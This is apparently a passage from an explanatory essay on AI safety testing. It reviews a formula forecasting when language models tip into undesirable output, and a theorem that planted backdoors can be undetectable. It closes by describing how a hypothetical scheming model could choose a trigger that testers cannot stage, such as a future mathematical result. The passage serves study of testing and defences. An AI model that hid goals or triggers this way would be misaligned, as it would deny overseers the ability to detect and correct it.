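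A model's attention mechanism draws information from earlier text according to such dot products. Johnson and Huo simplify the whole model to a single unit of attention and ask which kind of content it will favour next. If the conversation overlaps more with $D$ than with $B$, the answer is undesirable from the start. If it overlaps more with $B$, the model begins well. But it can still tip later if $B \cdot D$ is greater than $B \cdot B$, because then every desirable sentence it adds pulls the next one towards $D$. The number of desirable items before the switch is

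$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T}}$$

rounded up, or zero if the result is negative. $T$ is a constant that depends on the model's design. If $B \cdot B$ is greater than $B \cdot D$, a model that starts well can stay that way.

One of their illustrations uses two-number lists, $B = (0.8, 0)$ and $D = (0.9, 0.5)$. The conversation contains a question $A = (0.4, -0.3)$ twice and a remark $C$ twice. With $T = 1$, the denominator is $0.08 \times e^{0.64} \approx 0.152$. Each $A$ adds $0.11 \times e^{0.32} \approx 0.151$ to the numerator. If $C = (0.2, 0.2)$, which leans towards $D$, each $C$ subtracts about 0.141. The numerator is close to 0.02, so the ratio rounds up to $n^* = 1$ and the model tips after one acceptable item. If $C = (-0.2, -0.2)$, each $C$ adds about 0.102. The ratio is about 3.3, so the model produces four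 acceptable items before tipping.

Delayed tipping requires the vector $D$ to have a larger magnitude than $B$, since otherwise $B \cdot D$ can't exceed $B \cdot B$. Real models rescale their hidden states before attention, which removes much of the difference in magnitude. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that the parts of a model they leave out can shift the tipping point, but argue that these parts don't remove the effect.

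The tests used small and mostly old models. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, list seven: GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium from OpenAI, three Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, and two OPT models from Meta. The largest, Pythia-12B, has 12 billion parameters, and the other six have fewer than half a billion each. None has had the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. A follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), covers the same range of sizes. The physicists also ran the larger Llama-3.1-70B, but to study how its answers fluctuate as sampling becomes more random, not to test the forecast of when a model tips into undesirable behaviour.

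The seven models each answered three loaded questions, including "Are vaccines dangerous?", which made 21 cases. The formula forecast only whether undesirable content would appear immediately or after a delay. It was right in 19 cases. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports 18 of 19, which leaves out two borderline cases. Since undesirable content usually appeared immediately, a forecaster could also do well without the formula. In the earlier test, with six of these models, always predicting an immediate switch was right in 13 of 18 cases, and the formula was right in 16. An advantage of three cases is weak evidence for a general law. The procedure also makes its forecast only after the model has written one token.

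Johnson and Huo can't read the hidden states of commercial chatbots, so for these they rely on patterns in other people's data. In 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with people who had come to harm, the share of harmful content so far was the best predictor of more. The formula implies this, but so would any theory that models tend to produce text similar to what came before.

Johnson and Huo also asked a model the same questions in two orders. It gave undesirable answers to all of them in one order and acceptable answers in the other. The formula adds up the earlier items, so their order doesn't directly change the result. Order can still affect the sum through the model's replies, which become part of the conversation.

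The formula needs the conversation as an input, so it gives no warning before the trigger arrives. A developer could apply it in advance to thousands of imagined conversations. For models this small, though, letting the model answer and reading the result would be about as easy.

### Tendencies that no efficient test can find

These methods might improve, but there is a limit in principle on what testing can guarantee. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program to decide on loans. A dishonest firm could plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few of its digits. The researchers prove that the bank may have no feasible way to detect the backdoor.

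Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) and $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

$$\big|\,P(\text{test accepts } h) - P(\text{test accepts } \tilde h)\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the secret key gets longer. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial. The paper has two main results, which differ in what the tester may examine.

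- If the tester can only feed in inputs and see outputs, a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. No efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- If the tester also has the weights and the training data, undetectable backdoors are still possible for two simple kinds of network. For one, random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For the other, a network with one hidden layer, it assumes that it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden in a random network. This is the planted clique problem.

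Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and a proof of any one would also show that P does not equal NP, which is a famous open problem. The signature assumption is the safest, because secure signatures exist if any function at all is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The planted clique assumption is riskier, because algorithms only slightly slower than polynomial time already solve the problem. An efficient algorithm for lattice problems or planted clique would remove the guarantee for networks that rely on that problem, but would not affect the result about signatures.

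Three thousand clean runs leave open a failure rate of 0.1%, and more runs would lower that bound. The first result means that no feasible number of runs would expose a backdoor of this kind, because a tester without the key would never come across a triggering input. The second result means that access to hidden states doesn't guarantee detection either, although this result covers only simple networks, not language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a related worry about their own tool, that a model with a backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words.

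Some defences work without detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to every input, which can spoil the small changes that activate a backdoor, provided the defender knows roughly how large those changes are. A client could also supply the random numbers for training, since the second kind of backdoor works by tampering with them. Further training is less reliable, because signature-based backdoors can survive it.

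The theorem has much less bearing on tendencies that nobody planted. Its backdoors are hard to find because someone chose a secret key and built the classifier around it. Ordinary training has no such key, and nothing in it obviously rewards a model for hiding a tendency behind a problem that testers can't solve. Known triggers for unplanned misbehaviour, such as goal conflicts and threats of replacement, are situations that testers can stage. Jones and colleagues' extrapolation might also catch a tendency that shows up in ordinary situations.

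If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out an efficient general test for certifying that a model has no hidden triggers. A developer who trained a model honestly can argue that nobody had the opportunity to plant one, but a company that downloads a model from a stranger can't make that argument.

One of Carlsmith's schemers would fall between these two cases. Nobody planted its hostile goal, but it could choose its own trigger, and it would have a reason to pick one that testers can't fake. For example, it might wait for the solution to a mathematical problem that nobody could solve when it was trained. Its developers couldn't stage that situation in advance, but they could still look for the goal itself, which the schemer would need to have before the solution appeared.
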